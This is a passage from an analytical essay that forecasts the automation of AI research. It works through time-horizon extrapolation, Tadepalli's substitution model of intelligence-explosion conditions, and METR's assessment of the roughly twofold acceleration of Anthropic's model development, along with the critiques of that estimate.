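| Computer use | 2 minutes | 4 months | 12.3 | 49 | April 2029 |

The forecast date for mathematics is earlier than the one for software only because the mathematics horizon grows faster. The date for computer use is almost two years later than the one for software only because its horizon starts lower. Later measurements roughly fit both four-month rows. The software row gives a horizon of about 19 hours in May 2026, when METR put the best model at 16 hours or more. The computer-use row gives about 27 minutes in June 2026, compared with the 19 minutes estimated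 earlier from Claude Opus 4.8's scores. There is no later series for mathematics to compare.

The mixed row is a weighted geometric mean of the two horizons, with 80% of the weight on software. It comes to 46 minutes (100^0.8 × 2^0.2), but neither kind of task has that horizon. When the mean reaches 167 hours, in October 2027, the software horizon is about 365 hours and the computer-use horizon is a little over seven hours. A project that needs a month of computer use would have to wait another 18 months.

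Forecasters also choose the weights by judgment, and each ten percentage points they move from software to computer use delays the forecast date by a little over two months.

An average is more misleading when horizons in different domains grow at different rates. If the other 20% of the work has a two-minute horizon that doubles every 20 months, the rate METR found for Tesla's driving software, the average gains 0.8 ÷ 4 + 0.2 ÷ 20, or 0.21 doublings a month. It then doubles every 4.8 months and reaches 167 hours in April 2028. The horizon of the slow work is seven minutes by then, and it takes another 17 years to reach 167 hours.

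AI research involves no driving, and researchers can replace much mouse-based work with scripts. Slow progress on driving matters to the forecast only if AI improves as slowly at some necessary part of research. Judgment tasks are the obvious candidate, but nobody has measured a doubling time for them.

### How far plentiful work can make up for scarce work

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the AI governance organisation GovAI, applied it to research tasks. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats AI research as a continuous range of tasks and combines the output r(i) of each task i into total research output R:

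R = ( ∫ r(i)^((σ−1)/σ) di )^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula raises each task's output to a power, averages the results over all tasks, and then reverses the power. Suppose that AI multiplies output by 50 on 80% of tasks and leaves the other 20% unchanged. With a σ of 0.61, the power is −0.64. Fifty to that power is 0.082, and the average is 0.8 × 0.082 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.266. Reversing the power gives total output of about 8 times the original level. Other values of σ give very different totals from the same improvement:

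| σ | Total research output | How the tasks combine |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | The lowest output governs |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | Harmonic mean |
| 0.61 | 8 | Between harmonic and geometric mean |
| 1 | 23 | Weighted geometric mean |
| 2 | 34 | Between geometric and ordinary mean |
| Very large | 40 | Ordinary mean |

When σ is near 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so extra output on most of them is useless until the rest catch up. When σ is 1, the formula takes a weighted geometric mean of the tasks' outputs, as the mixed row did with time horizons. When σ is very large, it takes an ordinary average, and tasks whose output keeps growing faster than the rest eventually account for nearly all of it.

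The choice of anchor therefore implies a view about σ. A forecaster who extrapolates the slowest domain treats σ as close to 0, one who averages log horizons treats it as 1, and one who extrapolates the fastest domain treats it as far above 1. The correspondence is rough because a system whose time horizon doubles doesn't necessarily produce twice as much research. Tadepalli also restricts his model to σ below 1, so the table's last three rows extend his formula beyond that range.

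In practice, people would not keep doing the same work after AI had taken over most of the tasks. In Tadepalli's model they move to the tasks that AI can't do. If α is the share of tasks AI can do, there is a limit to total output even when AI labour is unlimited:

maximum output = human output without AI × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

With 80% of tasks automated and a σ of 0, the exponent is −1 and the maximum is 5 times human output. All the researchers now work on the remaining 20% of tasks, so each of those tasks gets five times as much labour. Total output also rises fivefold, because AI can easily match that increase on the automated tasks. With a σ of 0.61, the exponent is −2.56 and the maximum is about 62 times human output, because extra output on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage on the others.

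| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum at σ = 0 | Maximum at σ = 0.5 | Maximum at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times | 62 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | about 370 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 400 times | about 2,200 times |

Output approaches these limits slowly as AI labour grows. With 80% of tasks automated and a σ of 0.61, AI labour equal to 10 times the human workforce gives about 10 times human output, 100 times the workforce gives about 32 times, and 1,000 times gives about 52 times.

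The last-skill argument is therefore strong for predicting when research will be fully automated, but much weaker for predicting how fast research will go before then. If σ is around 0.6, research could go dozens of times faster while people still did a fifth of the tasks. If σ is near 0, research could go only five times faster with people doing that share.

### What anyone knows about σ

Tadepalli writes that no estimate of this σ exists. He takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, and notes that similar models use 0.5 and 0.67. Those models rely on estimates of how easily machines replace workers across the whole economy, which may have little to do with research. The closest evidence from AI companies concerns how easily computing power replaces researchers. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted all research computing, and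 about zero when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models. These results fall on opposite sides of 1, so they hardly narrow the range.

The eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merge per day offers an indirect test. A reader of Kwa's note on these figures pointed out that if coding and other work have to go together in fixed proportions, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding could at most double the output of both, because even instant coding would free only half the day.

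For other values of σ, a researcher who starts with an even split of time and reallocates it to get the most research done increases code output by a factor of 2s^σ ÷ (1 + s^(σ−1)), where s is how many times faster coding becomes. For code output to rise eightfold, coding must become 23 times faster if σ is 0.5, 16 times if it is 0.61, and 8 times if it is 1. In all three cases the researcher's total output rises by a factor of 2.7 to 2.8, which agrees with Kwa's conclusion that coding agents have more than doubled it.

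If the extra code is useful, the eightfold rise is evidence against a σ near 0 between coding and the rest of a researcher's job. But some of the code may add little, for example if researchers have agents write single-use programs they would not have bothered to write themselves. The rise also doesn't show whether more code can make up for a shortage of good research ideas, which is the substitution that matters most for automated research.

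### Two conditions for progress that sustains itself

Tadepalli uses the model to ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with a fixed number of researchers and fixed computing power. He calls this a software intelligence explosion. The obstacle is that each further gain takes more research than the last, because AI companies have already made easy improvements, such as removing duplicate text from training data.

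AI progress can offset this by raising capability or efficiency. In Tadepalli's terms, capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. Better work from the same computing power counts as higher efficiency, even though most people would call it an improvement in capability.

Neither greater efficiency nor greater capability is enough alone. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress, which economists call the Baumol effect. If only capability improves, the company has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Going from 40% to 80% of tasks, for example, halves the computing power available for each task. AI then does more kinds of research, but the company has no more AI labour than before.

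For each of these, Tadepalli calculates a return. Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the maximum output in the table above doubles. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if both returns exceed 1. He estimates them from yearly growth rates, all in natural logarithms:

efficiency returns = efficiency growth ÷ research input growth = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

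capability returns = (k × s × horizon growth) ÷ ((1 − σ) × research input growth) = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) = 3.45, allowing for rounding

The research input is the number of staff at the leading AI companies, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. Horizon growth of 1.93 corresponds to METR's software doubling time of 131 days since 2023. The share s is the part of that growth due to better methods rather than more computing power for training. The number k describes how research hours are spread over tasks of different lengths. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no longer ones. With a k of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the work that people still do. After two doublings, people do about 16% of the original work, and after three, about 7%.

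At the baseline, each doubling of cumulative research raises the maximum output about 11-fold but makes AI only 2.1 times as efficient. Efficiency is therefore the tighter constraint, and its returns would fall below the threshold of 1 if they were about 6% lower.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of them, and only the capability condition held in another 37%. Efficiency was the lower return in 80% of all simulations. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose.

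The speed of the acceleration also depends on the returns. In the long run, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the growth rate by 2^(r−1), where r is the lower of the two returns. If r is 1.07, the growth rate rises by only about 5% per doubling, and progress would take about 14 doublings to become twice as fast. If r is 2.21, the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval, the growth rate would more than double with each doubling of research.

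Efficiency growth accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold. Tadepalli pooled four estimates of this growth, ranging from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest alone would give efficiency returns of 0.1, and the highest 1.36. Returns also differ by research field. Earlier studies that Tadepalli compares with his own estimated the returns to software research at 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

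### A slower domain in the same model

Most of the numbers on the capability side come from software tasks. The horizon growth comes from METR's suite, Tadepalli estimated k from 96 tasks in that suite with measured human times, and s comes from a study of the same horizon series. His result therefore applies to AI research only if the rest of the work resembles METR's tasks.

Capability returns are proportional to horizon growth, so the formula can be applied to a different domain by changing the growth rate. A 20-month doubling time is a growth rate of 0.42 a year instead of 1.93, which reduces capability returns from 3.45 to about 0.75. Acceleration would then fade, because returns are below 1. The table repeats the calculation for other doubling times, with the other inputs unchanged. The values of σ are Tadepalli's baseline and the two ends of his range.

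| Doubling time of the horizon | σ = 0 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (contest mathematics) | 1.9 | 5.0 | 11 |
| 4 months (software, approximately) | 1.5 | 3.7 | 8.6 |
| 8 months | 0.7 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 20 months (Tesla's driving software) | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.7 |

With a σ of 0.61, a domain passes the capability condition if its horizon doubles in less than about 15 months. Mathematics, software and probably computer use pass easily. Using one rather than another would not change Tadepalli's baseline result, because efficiency is the tighter constraint for any doubling time under about 14 months. With a σ of 0, the doubling time has to be under six months to pass, and the choice of domain matters much more.

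In Tadepalli's sensitivity analysis, horizon growth accounts for almost none of the uncertainty. But he varied the doubling time only between 107 and 161 days, the confidence interval for METR's software suite. Horizon growth would matter more if the range included kinds of research work where horizons grow more slowly.

Using one growth rate is crude because research contains both fast and slow domains. Suppose that 80% of the work people still do is like software, with a horizon that doubles every four months, and the other 20% has a horizon that doubles every 20 months. After 20 months, the software horizon has doubled five times, leaving about 1% of that work, and the slow horizon has doubled once, leaving about 40%. The slow work now makes up about 90% of the work people still do. From then on, the amount left for people shrinks at close to the slow rate, and capability returns approach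 0.75. Starting with a smaller share of slow work only delays this.

In an average of log horizons, by contrast, the slow domain's weight stays at 20% however far it falls behind. Tadepalli's model, in which that weight grows, supports METR's remark about the last skills. It also shows that output can grow a lot before AI has those skills. If people did all the research at the start of the example, the maximum output after 20 months would be about 11 times human output with a σ of 0 and about 490 times with a σ of 0.61, although reaching it would take enormous amounts of AI labour.

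The estimate of k is also weak. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, the cut-off Tadepalli used, and none has a measured time above 18.5 hours. When he used a one-hour cut-off, k fell to 0.52, so each doubling of the horizon would automate about 30% of the remaining work instead of 60%. Even at software's growth rate, capability returns would then be about 1.4 if σ is 0.61 and 0.5 if σ is 0.

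Counting research tasks directly would be better. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has divided its model research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI has automated it. But the company publishes only totals, so he couldn't use the list.

The model also leaves out two things that other forecasters consider important. In the model, computing power is used only to run AI researchers, so a shortage of computing for experiments can't slow progress. An AI system that chooses research directions better than any human is treated only as more efficient, so the model can't represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. The model also never reaches full automation, so it is unsuitable for dating the milestones in the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

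### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence on whether AI already speeds up its own development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

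The main measurement is a 1.9-fold speedup since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. Those two numbers express METR's judgment, though some accounts report them as a confidence interval.

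According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an earlier Anthropic document put the speedup at about 1.7, and adding newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump in early 2026 followed by normal progress.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup. It guesses that AI caused 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their work and contributed little on its own. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that, according to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant autonomous contributions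 to the most important stages of training.

These figures allow a rough test of σ. Rodriguez reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, under human supervision. With a quarter of tasks automated, Tadepalli's formula gives a maximum output of 1.3 times human output if σ is 0, and 2.1 times if σ is 0.61. A pace of 1.7 fits only the higher value. But the test is weak, because Claude also speeds up work that people still lead, and the model can't represent this because it treats each task as either automatable or not. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of research output. And if METR's low figure of 1.3 is right, AI's share of the speedup would be about 1.2, which fits both values.

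METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing power or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This matters because the model leaves out computing power for experiments, one of the most plausible bottlenecks. METR isn't confident in the conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Zvi notes that Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the public version.

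METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. His reason is plausible, but because of the redactions, outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment for the 80% figure, which matters most for judging whether AI is accelerating itself.

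METR seems to have been willing to contradict its host. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time. The risk report had put the speedup at less than a factor of two. Rodriguez writes that METR got 1.97 when it used the company's private numbers.

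### Objections to the twofold estimate

Critics have mostly criticized the benchmark trend. Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he estimates a speedup of about 1.4. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. Shlegeris is right about the report, but Ord's reading is still reasonable for anyone who can see only the public evidence.

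According to Bot Mutiny, METR's own variations on the analysis gave speedups between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Rodriguez reports METR's view that this figure may be lower because Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than theirs. If Anthropic was catching up, the speedup is weaker evidence about AI research in general, because a company that is behind can copy methods that others have found.

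Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make that period a poor baseline. If normal growth were 20% faster, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. According to Rodriguez, Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but says the check convinced him.

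A more serious limitation for forecasts of automated research is that all the tests in the index are easy to grade. Epoch AI raised the same concern about its own analysis of the faster progress since 2024, noting that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. The index could also understate progress. METR points out that growth in AI's mathematics scores has not sped up much, although AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

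An index like this is a weighted mix of domains, so its growth depends on the weights. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and other agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the top end. Suppose progress on coding became 2.5 times as fast and the pace of progress on mathematics stayed the same. An index with 60% of its weight on coding and the rest on mathematics would grow 1.9 times as fast, while one with 20% on coding would grow 1.3 times as fast. Todd prefers Anthropic's index because he thinks coding matters more for starting a feedback loop. That is a reasonable choice for detecting the start of acceleration, but how far the acceleration goes probably depends on judgment tasks,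 which neither index measures.

### Whether the acceleration compounds

Forecasters disagree most about what a twofold speedup leads to. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report. Rodriguez describes the same possibility, with two years of progress taking one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. Because the time halves at each step, even an endless series would finish within two years.

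In Tadepalli's terms, a series that halves like this requires returns well above 1. At his baseline of 1.07, progress would accelerate so slowly that it would be indistinguishable from steady growth for a long time. If a slow domain reduced the lower return to 0.75, the growth rate would eventually fall by about 16% with each doubling of cumulative research.

METR's result can't settle which of these possibilities is right, because Tadepalli's conditions apply to a company whose computing power stays fixed, and Anthropic's grew throughout the period. Training compute grew no faster than before, but its steady growth still contributed to progress. Anthropic's speedup shows that AI now makes a large contribution to AI development, but not that the contribution would keep growing if computing power stopped growing or if researchers ran out of work whose results a program can check.
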